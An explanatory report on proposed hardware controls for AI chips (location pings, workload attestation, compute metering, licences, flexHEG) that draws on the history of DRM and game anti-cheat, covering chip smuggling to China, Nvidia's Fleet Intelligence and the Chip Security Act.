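# What the history of anti-cheat and DRM teaches about controls built into AI chips

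## Why are controls on AI chips compared with DRM and anti-cheat?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features in or attached to an AI chip that verify or enforce a rule about where the chip is or how its owner uses it. AI chips are the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models, and the American firm Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, and much of the interest in HEMs comes from its trouble enforcing that rule. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper by Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the US government has no reliable way to learn who holds a chip after it leaves the exporter. It describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller,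 installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. With an HEM, the chip itself would help enforce the rule. Depending on the proposal, it would show roughly where it is, prove what software it runs, or stop working without a valid licence.

Supporters and critics of building controls into AI chips both compare the controls with two older technologies, digital rights management (DRM) and anti-cheat. DRM restricts how a buyer can copy, play or run a digital work. Anti-cheat is software, sometimes backed by hardware checks, that detects or blocks cheating in online games. Both sides draw the comparison because, in all three cases, a maker or a state wants to enforce a rule through a machine held by the person the rule binds.

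### The owner as the attacker

Most computer security protects an owner against outsiders. A bank and its customer, for example, both want to keep thieves out of the account, so the customer has no reason to disable the security. In games, the PC's owner may want to defeat it. Xbox's *Building a Trusted Gaming Future* (2025) points out that players install cheats on purpose and switch off the protections that would stop them, whereas ordinary malware gets onto a PC without the owner's knowledge.

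*Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach* (2023) defines what security researchers call a "man-at-the-end" attacker as someone who has full control over the system on which the protected software runs and can study it at leisure with any tool. It gives bypassing a licence check and cheating in a game as examples of this attack. A company that buys AI chips and wants to escape a limit on their use would be in the same position.

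Software alone protects poorly against this attacker. A protected program must contain everything it needs to run, including its keys and checks, and the attacker can inspect all of it. Current practical methods of software protection cannot completely prevent attacks, according to *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025). Designers have therefore moved the most important secrets and checks into hardware that the owner possesses but cannot easily read or alter.

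### The building blocks

The **root of trust** is the small part of a device, usually holding a secret key, on which all its other security checks depend. No deeper part of the device can check it, so outsiders have to rely on the manufacturer's assurance that it works. One example is the Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that ensures the device runs only Apple's genuine operating system and firmware (the low-level software built into a device).

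**Secure boot** is a start-up process that runs only code signed with an approved key. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. According to Microsoft's *Secure Boot*, when a PC starts, its firmware checks the signature on each piece of start-up software and passes control to the operating system only if the signatures are valid. Phones do much the same, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023), a long essay in favour of limits on advanced AI, cites them as a precedent for AI chips because most modern phones install only approved system software.

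**Measured boot** keeps a tamper-resistant record of the code that ran, and blocks nothing. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* draws the contrast: secure boot verifies the next component before running it, while measured boot only records a digest of it for someone to check later. A doorman and a visitors' book at an office differ in the same way. The record depends on a hash function, written H below, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. At each step of the start-up the machine computes

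new record = H(old record joined to H(next component)).

Each value therefore depends on everything before it. Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* describes servers where the component that holds the record only lets other software read it or add to it, so a program that ran early in the start-up cannot erase its own entry.

**Remote attestation** is a signed statement that a device sends to a remote server about its identity and the software it is running. An employer might use it on work laptops. Microsoft's *Control the health of Windows devices* describes how a managed laptop proves to a remote service that it started up properly.

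The **Trusted Platform Module (TPM)** is a security component in most modern PCs that stores keys and signs the record of the boot. Many people rely on one without knowing it when they encrypt a disk with BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows. The disk unlocks only if the boot measurements show that the machine started as expected, according to Microsoft's account of server security. It therefore stays locked if a thief starts the computer with other software.

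A TPM does not collect measurements itself, so everything built on it depends on another component to supply them. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the internet engineers' reference description of remote attestation, notes this limitation and gives an example. Code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system's core before starting it. If the earliest code has a flaw, the TPM may put a valid signature on a false record.

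A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a protected area of a processor meant to shield code and data even from the machine's owner. Phones use this kind of hardware to keep fingerprint data on the device. Birkholz and colleagues describe a use closer to DRM, in which a manufacturer ships a device containing an encrypted machine-learning model and releases the key only after the protected area has passed attestation. This lets the customer use the model without being able to inspect it.

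### One attestation exchange

Suppose a game publisher wants to admit only PCs that started up with approved software. A server first sends the PC a challenge, which is a new random number. The PC's TPM then uses a key that never leaves it to sign a report containing the challenge and a record of the software loaded at startup. Because the number is new each time, a player cannot save the report from a clean start and send it again after loading a cheat.

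A server called the verifier now checks the report. It confirms that the signature comes from a genuine TPM, which it can do only because the manufacturer has vouched for the key. It also compares the boot record with a list of approved states, or "known-good values". The result goes to the publisher, who decides how to respond and can limit access instead of refusing it. CIAOPS's *All the Guards* describes a Windows version of this exchange, in which a machine may get access to the full network or only to a limited quarantine network.

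Call of Duty, a series of shooting games, uses an exchange of this kind. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) made a TPM and secure boot compulsory on PCs. It also announced remote attestation for the launch of Black Ops 7 on 14 November 2025, with Microsoft's cloud servers as the verifier. Activision chose a remote server because players can falsify checks that run on their own PCs. By the fourth season, in June 2026, players whose PCs failed the check went into a separate matchmaking pool, with one playlist in Black Ops 7 and one in its companion game Warzone, according to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026). A player whose PC passes still fails if a friend in the same party has a PC that fails.

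Some designs record more than the start-up. *TPM-Attest* (2026), an open-source scheme for games on Linux, also logs every program and software library the machine has run since it booted. Its server can verify the whole report in under 15 seconds.

A successful check shows only that a machine matches an entry on somebody's list. The approved software may still have flaws, and the person at the keyboard may be dishonest. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and they also give a warning that applies directly to exported chips. Physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, so a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but distrust an identical one that belongs to somebody else.

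### What DRM and anti-cheat protect

DRM protects works that people can copy, such as films, songs, e-books and games. The buyer's machine has to decode the work to play it. Anyone who captures the decoded version can pass it to people who never encounter the protection, and the publisher has no practical way to recall those copies. A single success by one skilled person may therefore be enough to end the work's protection.

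Anti-cheat protects the fairness of a live service. A cheat spoils matches while it works, but the publisher runs the servers and can later change the game, improve detection and ban the account. The publisher also has evidence from outside the player's machine. Activision, for example, trained machine-learning systems on millions of hours of play to tell natural aim from the precision of an automatic aiming program. Many publishers also run kernel-level anti-cheat on the player's machine. It has the operating system's highest privileges, so it can look for cheats that hide from ordinary programs.

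Proposed controls on AI chips resemble both anti-cheat and DRM. A chip that answers regular location checks from a server depends on continuing contact, much as an online game does. A chip that carries a licence and counts down its permitted work while offline has to enforce the rule on its own, so it is more like a disc player.

### The same history, cited for and against

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers use this history to argue that chip controls are practical. They write that much of the necessary technology is already widely used: the iPhone's chip stops people from installing unauthorised apps, Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use the TPM to combat cheating. They add that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the features their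 proposal needs.

The iPhone and the gaming PC are better parallels for AI chips than Google's data centres, because their controls restrain the owner. Google is checking its own machines, so it wants the check to succeed. Even so, a game's TPM requirement is evidence that a publisher can deploy attestation on ordinary PCs, but little evidence of how much cheating attestation prevents.

The CNAS report acknowledges that existing commercial products typically offer no defence against a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware in hand, and that the "adversary" may simply be a company that wants to evade a regulation. It estimates that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of technical work. The think tank's working paper of December 2024 repeats the phone and game examples and adds a bad precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip,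 which had a built-in back door that let officials read private data. On this view, policymakers should copy the Secure Enclave rather than the Clipper chip.

The security engineer Chris Rohlf (2024) read the same proposals three months after the January report and was more pessimistic. He wrote that they essentially combine remote attestation with tamper detection, which makes them "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation. He expects an adversary to find and exploit any weakness in an HEM. TEEs are a natural foundation for an HEM, but they often have the same kinds of programming errors as ordinary software, and a state can obtain many chips on which to practise physical attacks.

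Rohlf grants that the Secure Enclave, the supporters' best example, has largely held up in recent years. But he argues that a government would spend far more to break an HEM, because doing so defeats an export control, whereas breaking the protection on an iPhone gives the attacker control of a phone. An HEM is also harder to repair, because the device that needs the update is in the adversary's hands.

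Both sides accept that the components exist and that today's versions would be unsafe to rely on against a determined state. They disagree about whether further engineering can fix this. CNAS treats it as a development project of known length, while Rohlf thinks an implementation would have to be "near perfect" to be worth much in the long run. A possible compromise is to require less of the hardware. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that chips should be tamper-evident, so that an inspector can see that someone has interfered with them, but need not be tamper-proof. The January CNAS report also recommends tamper-evidence, as an early step where inspectors can visit.

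### Five tests for the historical record

What happened to real systems after release is better evidence of a protection's strength than whether it was ever broken, since almost any protection in an attacker's possession will fail eventually. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) also found no universally accepted way to evaluate software protections, partly because attackers can reach their goals by so many routes. Five tests help in interpreting the evidence from real systems.

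Time to break is the time from a system's release to the first public method of defeating it that ordinary users could apply. A film or game may earn much of its revenue early, so protection that lasts a few months can be worth buying. For chips, the measure can overstate how long a control lasted. Hobbyists usually announce a success, but a government that found a way past an export control would have good reason to keep it secret, and the break could become public years later or never.

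A protection's strength depends on the money, skill and equipment needed to break it, and on how far a single success spreads. *Extended Report on the Obfuscated Integration of Software Protections* (2019) explains that protections of this kind mostly target attackers with an economic motive, and succeed when the expected return looks too small to bother with. A class break, which is a single flaw or leaked secret that defeats every device of the same design, undermines this deterrent because others can repeat the first attack with little money or effort. Rohlf therefore wants the money and effort needed to defeat chips to rise with the number of chips.

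Renewability is the ability to repair a system after a break, by updating its software or cancelling its keys. For example, in 2025 Activision said that remote attestation would stop players from bypassing or spoofing the protections in Call of Duty. Techopedia reports that when claims later spread online that players could do so, the company replied that Microsoft had already fixed the vulnerability. The repair was possible because the player's PC needs the publisher's servers, which gives the publisher leverage that the maker of a device that works offline doesn't have.

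Controls meant to stop attackers can also affect lawful users, which is easy to overlook. Activision admits that some PCs fail attestation because of hardware or firmware faults, even when the player hasn't tampered with anything. Certain versions of AMD's TPM software return an error during the check, and Activision has to wait for manufacturers to supply fixes. A PC that hasn't been tampered with can also fail because it can't reach the verifier. Kernel-level anti-cheat raises a different problem. Klausner (2024), in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, examined the four most common systems and found that two, FACEIT Anti-Cheat and Vanguard, behave like rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide deep in an operating system.

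The remaining test is who gains power. Whoever writes the list of approved states decides which machines are acceptable, and whoever holds the signing keys can change the rule after the sale. They may use these powers for purposes far from the original one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that chip companies could use such mechanisms to enforce their own terms of service. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and connected them to train AI, which breaches the company's terms and sometimes costs less than using data-centre chips. Chips that reported how they were used would help Nvidia keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate.

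## What would the proposed chip controls do, and how far have they got?

Much of the American interest in chip controls is a response to smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers had in early 2026.

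### The scale of the smuggling

Nobody knows how many chips have been smuggled. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that indictments and investigative journalism had revealed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together set a minimum. CNAS and the research group Epoch AI have built statistical models on those cases to estimate the total. Their results depend heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. For example, 50,000 known smuggled chips would imply a total of 100,000 if investigators had found half of all smuggled chips, but 500,000 if they had found a tenth.

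Nvidia has not supplied a better figure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Senators also pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that they suspect of diverting chips to China. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, calls the answers evasive and considers the number the most important thing for the hearings to establish.

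The way AI chips are made and sold helps smugglers. American firms design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but factories in other countries make them, so US officers have few chances to intercept a shipment. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, looks for diversion using trade data, intelligence, tips from industry and visits to buyers abroad. Feldgoise thinks that no system could stop all smuggling and that the realistic aim is to find and break up the large rings.

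### Five kinds of control

Five main kinds of control would work through the chip itself. The table lists them from least to most intrusive, with ratings from Ansari's April 2026 review of 20 mechanisms, some of which need no special chip. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and did not try to build or break any of the mechanisms.

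| Control | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based location verification | A random number from a server at a known place | A signed reply, whose delay gives a maximum distance | The regulator or chip maker that reads the result | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Workload attestation | Measurements of the software and the job | A signed statement about the job | The regulator that checks the statement | Requires R&D |
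| Compute metering | A count of the chip's operations | A running total, or a halt at a limit | Whoever sets the limit | Requires R&D |
| Usage licences and off-switches | A signed, expiring permission | Normal, reduced or no operation | Whoever signs the permission | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | A set of rules, and all traffic to and from the AI chip | A verifiable record, or a blocked operation | Whoever approves the rules | Requires R&D |

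### Checking where a chip is

Ping-based location verification narrows down where a chip is by timing signals between it and servers at known places. As in a game's attestation check, a server sends a new random number and the chip signs it with its secret key, which identifies the chip. The server also measures how long the exchange takes, which gives the chip's maximum distance from the server because no signal travels faster than light.

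In optical fibre, signals cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go out and come back, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a reply arrives after 5 ms, the signal has travelled at most 1,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 500 km of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the buyer has declared a data centre there. That range includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, but nowhere in mainland China. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 ms. A 5 ms reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, though it doesn't show which building the chip is in.

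A more cautious verifier would allow for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, which is faster than light in fibre. The same 5 ms reply then gives a limit of 750 km. Mainland China is still well outside the circle.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. Busy networks, indirect cable routes and the chip's own processing all add delay, so a chip in Singapore could also take 26 ms to answer. Honest operators with poor connections would get inconclusive results. The verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest reply. It can also use several servers to narrow down the location, since the chip must be inside all of their circles.

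Even so, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). In fibre, only a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay corresponds to an error of 32 km. This accuracy is enough for most rules about countries, but not for reliably telling nearby data centres apart.

The method is cheap because it needs no new chip. Ansari cites an estimate by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, already contains a TEE that could sign the replies. A regulator would also need a register of where each chip is supposed to be. Ansari rates the register as near-term.

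The timing method depends on the secret key staying in the chip, because another machine with the key could answer in the chip's place. Ansari considers the method harder to deceive than satellite positioning and treats large-scale deception as a theoretical concern. Voltgrid News, however, relays the view that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

CSET's researchers compared ping-based verification with inspections (in person, by post and by video), inventory software and other electronic ways of locating a chip. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria, and that in CSET's cost simulation inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. CSET still wants inspectors,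 because an unexpected location is only a lead that someone has to follow up. It also expects location checks to make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are supposed to be. The Megaspeed case, as McGuire describes it, raises a similar problem with ownership. Suppliers sent Megaspeed chips without an export licence because on paper it was based in Singapore, and investigators have yet to establish whether Nvidia knew that Megaspeed was a shell company for Chinese interests. A location check could have shown that chips had left for China, but not who controlled the chips that stayed.

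The US government has dealt with this gap through ordinary regulation. On 16 November 2026 it issued a rule that requires a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also stops Chinese companies from renting large quantities of chips that they are not allowed to buy.

### Proving what a chip is running

Workload attestation would apply remote attestation to the AI job itself. A developer runs the job inside a TEE, which measures it and signs a report for a regulator to check. In Ansari's examples, a developer might prove that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, that it did not train on a prohibited dataset, or that the computing power used in training stayed below a threshold. The regulator would not have to see the model or the data.

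This requires much more of the hardware than a game's anti-cheat check does. Call of Duty's check covers how a PC started, whereas a regulator would want a reliable statement about a job that may run for months on thousands of chips. The H100 has the basic parts, including keys fused into the chip during manufacture, secure boot and signed reports. But the studies Ansari reviewed describe protection that covers one chip at a time, with later Nvidia generations expected to extend it to groups. Ansari therefore considers TEEs suitable for small, bounded checks sooner than for a whole training run.

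Another method is to check the training afterwards. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, the chip's firmware periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training. The firmware computes a hash of each snapshot and either stores the hash or sends it to a server that the regulator trusts. Later, inspectors collect the logs from a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that matches them. They can repeat parts of the training to see whether one snapshot leads to the next.

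The developer would not want to hand over its model for the checks, so Shavit suggests running them on a neutral group of computers that both sides agree on. Cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about the model would be neater, but they take too much computation at this scale. Shavit leaves a provably secure and efficient version of the scheme to future research.

### Counting the computation

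Several laws already use the amount of computation as a rough measure of how capable a model is. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Regulators rely on developers to report the figure. A meter inside the chip would give regulators an independent technical way to check it, which Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked.

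To tell whether a developer had crossed the threshold, a regulator would have to add up readings from every chip the developer used, without counting the same work twice. A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the top speed of an H100, would take more than 300 years to reach 10²⁵ operations, but 10,000 of them would take less than 12 days.

Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest uses counters that the H100 already has, which record operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. Engineers built them to find faults, and firmware can access them, so Ansari judges this design the weakest against an owner who wants to cheat. It may be good enough for a cloud company that cooperates with its government.

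A design by the engineer James Petrie would scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each with its own allowance of computation that runs down as the chip works. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Having so many blocks provides redundancy, but each is physically exposed, with no single barrier around them all. The remaining design, which puts the meter in a separate, enclosed processor, is covered with flexHEG below.

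None of these meters exists as a working prototype. Even a perfect one would measure only how much computation a developer had used, so a regulator could still misjudge the resulting model. Ansari lists ways a developer can improve a model without doing a large training run itself, such as transferring abilities from a bigger model or using more computation when the model answers questions.

### Licences and off-switches

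A usage licence is a signed, expiring permission that a chip needs to run at full speed, or to run at all. In Petrie's design, each security block produces a random number, and the licensing authority signs a permission that includes it. The block checks the signature against a public key in its read-only memory before adding to its usage allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block interferes with logic that the chip needs to work properly. As in attestation, the new random number stops an owner from reusing an old permission.

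Under a milder proposal from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, a chip whose licence expired would drop to 1% of its normal performance. RAND's researchers compare this with Intel On Demand, a commercial product in which customers pay to unlock features already in a processor. The comparison supports the claim that a maker can build and sell such a lock, but Rohlf's objection to the iPhone example, that a government would try much harder to break the lock, applies here too.

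A location check only helps if someone notices a problem and acts on it, whereas a licensed chip stops working unless someone renews its licence. The licensing authority could therefore disable chips smuggled abroad by withholding the next licence, even if nobody knew where they were. But a lawful operator's chips would also stop working if the authority went offline, made a mistake or fell out with the operator's government.

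Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because many states would refuse to depend on chips that a foreign authority could switch off. Some researchers propose requiring signatures from several governments before a licence is valid or a large training run can begin. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative. It has no prototype, and its supporters still have to settle who would sign, how the signers would manage the keys and what would happen if one did not respond.

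Nvidia opposes any off-switch. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argued that such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It also said that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, though most of the proposals here would be public. The concern about hackers is harder to dismiss, because anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue licences to smugglers, and a flaw in the switch could let an attacker disable chips in hospitals or research laboratories as well as those in China.

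Another proposed control would allow fast links only within a fixed group of approved chips and slow all other connections, because frontier training needs large numbers of chips that exchange data quickly. Ansari rates this design as speculative and doubts its long-term value, because developers are learning to train models over slow links. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (weights) on machines spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections.

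### FlexHEG, the guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) would combine most of the controls above in one device, a guarantee processor that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor would supervise all of the AI chip's instructions and data. It could count operations, record hashes of the training data, enforce a licence and sign statements about what the chip had done.

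It could also support claims about what a developer had not done. If the records account for all the computation a group of chips performed, no capacity remains for a hidden training run. Ansari explains that this depends on complete accounting, so a regulator would need guarantee processors on all relevant chips and confidence that it knew of every such chip.

If sensors detected someone opening the enclosure, the device would erase its secrets to keep the keys from an attacker, and could permanently disable the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. If rough handling or a cooling fault set off the sensors, the same response would destroy an honest owner's expensive chip, so designers would have to make false alarms extremely rare.

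Petrie and colleagues recommend basing flexHEG's root of trust on public designs, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, so that outsiders, including foreign buyers, can check how it works instead of trusting the maker. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but a single successful attack on it defeats all the protections inside. No one has published an answer to how much the AI chip would slow down if another processor mediated all its traffic.

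The designers are confident that some version is feasible. They accept that early versions may have to be less secure and enforce simpler rules, and that strong physical protection could take several years.

### What regulators could use now

The mechanisms that Ansari rates as deployable today mostly depend on institutions rather than chips. They include export controls, physical inspections, trade data analysis, power-use monitoring, and cloud companies' billing records and ability to refuse customers. Licensing is deployable as a reporting requirement, but hardware-enforced licensing still needs research. Of the five controls in the table, only the software version of location checking could become deployable soon.

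Some of the deployable tools also work only if the person being monitored cooperates. Researchers have trained software to recognise AI training from signs such as power consumption and network traffic, and it was 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, so its accuracy against smugglers is largely unknown.

The more ambitious controls would take most of a decade to have much effect. Ansari cites CNAS, which estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. On those figures, controls whose development began at the end of 2026 would take effect between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. They would not cover chips already sold, which could stay in use until their owners replaced them.

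A few companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States make almost all advanced chips, so a small number of governments can require a new feature. Ansari argues that if China or others build competitive factories before the controls are ready, buyers will be able to choose chips without them.

### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia opposes kill switches, but its Fleet Intelligence service is the closest thing to a chip control in wide use. Nvidia introduced it in 2025 for customers with many GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI work). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is free and open source. It shows customers where their GPUs are, monitors the equipment's health and uses cryptography to check its integrity. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU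 Locations* (2026), the service assesses location from data the servers report and from signal delay.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neocloud" providers (newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. These providers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. NVIDIA said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that the company would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. According to Voltgrid News, Reuters presented the move as new tracking technology to stop the illegal diversion of high-end AI chips.

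The announcement extended an approach that Nvidia was already reported to be taking in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies there have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

The figure of 100,000 is hard to interpret because Nvidia did not say how many of its GPUs are in use. It is well below the 450,000 chips that smugglers may have taken to China in two years. Nvidia also gave no start date for the requirement, no list of the chips it covers and no penalty for companies that refuse. The tool relies on signed reports, which Voltgrid News says work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on older ones such as the H100.

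Fleet Intelligence depends on commercial pressure, much as a game publisher does when it requires players to run its anti-cheat. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin that the company would gladly adopt the tool if doing so helped it win approval for sales. He also complained that the new export rule added another layer of compliance for honest customers who had already passed background checks.

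This pressure is strongest on companies that want to buy more chips. A smuggler has less to lose, and a chip in a secret Chinese data centre would probably send no reports at all. Auditors would therefore have to investigate missing reports to find out whether the chip had broken down, lost its connection or left the country.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would legally require some form of checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by a blogger with no legal training, quotes the bill's central clauses. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow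 reliable checks on whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern".

The definition is much broader than the name, which suggests a feature inside the chip. It covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security measures, and expressly includes periodic audits at the buyer's site. Ping-based location verification is another option. The Commerce Department would need to choose only one of these, so it could satisfy the clause by sending auditors and leave the chips unchanged.

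The timetable also favours existing methods. The clause calls for verification "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Companies need years to design a new AI chip and put it into production, so a one-year deadline points to inspections, or to software for chips that already have suitable security features. The clause calls for evidence that someone has diverted a chip, which is a much smaller demand than requiring an off-switch.

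Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Nuclear inspectors guard against this by arriving unannounced. The criticism is reasonable, but the Commerce Department could still require surprise visits in the detailed rules. CSET's four criteria would help the department by excluding most of the weaker options. CSET would at first let companies choose any method that met the criteria.

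Rehman also considers a year too long, and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter deadlines. Rehman blames the longer deadline on pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip makers' trade body, but says this is an assumption. The department could act before the deadline.

The bill's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add the bill and two other export-control measures to that act. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment.

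On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the three bills to the defence package, which congressional leaders expected to release within days. McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress would probably pass all three by the end of the year.

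On that date the Chip Security Act was still not law, and its wording could change in the final package. If the committee's timetable holds and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

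## How long did copy protection hold?

Copy protection systems have lasted from about two weeks to more than twelve years before someone publicly defeated them. The table covers seven of them. CSS and AACS encrypt the films on DVD and Blu-ray discs, and HDCP encrypts the video signal between a player and a screen. On the consoles and the iPhone, secure boot and related checks stop owners from running software the maker has not approved.

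| System | Release | First public defeat | Time between | General weakness | Could the maker repair devices already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | November 1996 | October 1999 | 2 years 11 months | Short keys and a weak cipher | No |
| Blu-ray (AACS) | June 2006 | January 2007 | 7 months | Keys exposed by player software on PCs | Partly: new discs could exclude leaked keys |
| HDCP | February 2000 (specification) | September 2010 | 10 years 7 months | Leaked master key | No |
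| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | August 2010 | 3 years 9 months | Software flaw, then exposed signing keys | Partly |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018 | 1 year 1 month | Flaw in unchangeable start-up code | No |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | March 2026 | 12 years 4 months | Physical attack on unchangeable start-up code | No, but it affects only the 2013 model |
| iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | About two weeks | A long series of software flaws | Mostly, through updates |

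HDCP and the Xbox One lasted longest, but both times need some qualification. Cryptographers warned in 2001 that HDCP's mathematics would not keep its master key secret, so the design was known to be unsound for most of the time it lasted. The Xbox One has been broken, but few owners could repeat the attack. If we count only methods that ordinary users can apply, its protection was still holding in March 2026.

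### One copy is enough

In 2002 four Microsoft employees set out the best-known argument for why one leaked copy can end a work's protection. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, use "darknet" to mean all the networks and technologies through which people share digital works, including discs that friends hand to each other. They make three assumptions:

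- Some fraction of users will be able to get any widely distributed work in a form that permits copying.
- Users will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users.

The argument needs only a tiny fraction of buyers to be experts. If each of n buyers independently has a probability p of extracting a clean copy, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

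1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each buyer has a one in 100,000 chance of leaking an unprotected copy. With a thousand buyers, the chance of at least one leak is about 1%. With a million buyers, it is 99.995%. Once a copy leaks, everyone else can download it without defeating the protection.

The strength of the protection may therefore matter less than how fast copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argue that even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached all interested users instantly. Even weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would need its own expert to break it. By 2002, music sharing had moved a long way towards instant distribution. In the early 1990s, people passed cassettes and floppy disks around by hand, which could take days or weeks, and they had no good way to search for a title, but the internet removed both obstacles.

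The four also argued that stronger protection can drive customers towards piracy, because a song with DRM is less useful to its buyer than a free copy without it. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and price, and thought a vendor would probably earn more from unprotected works.

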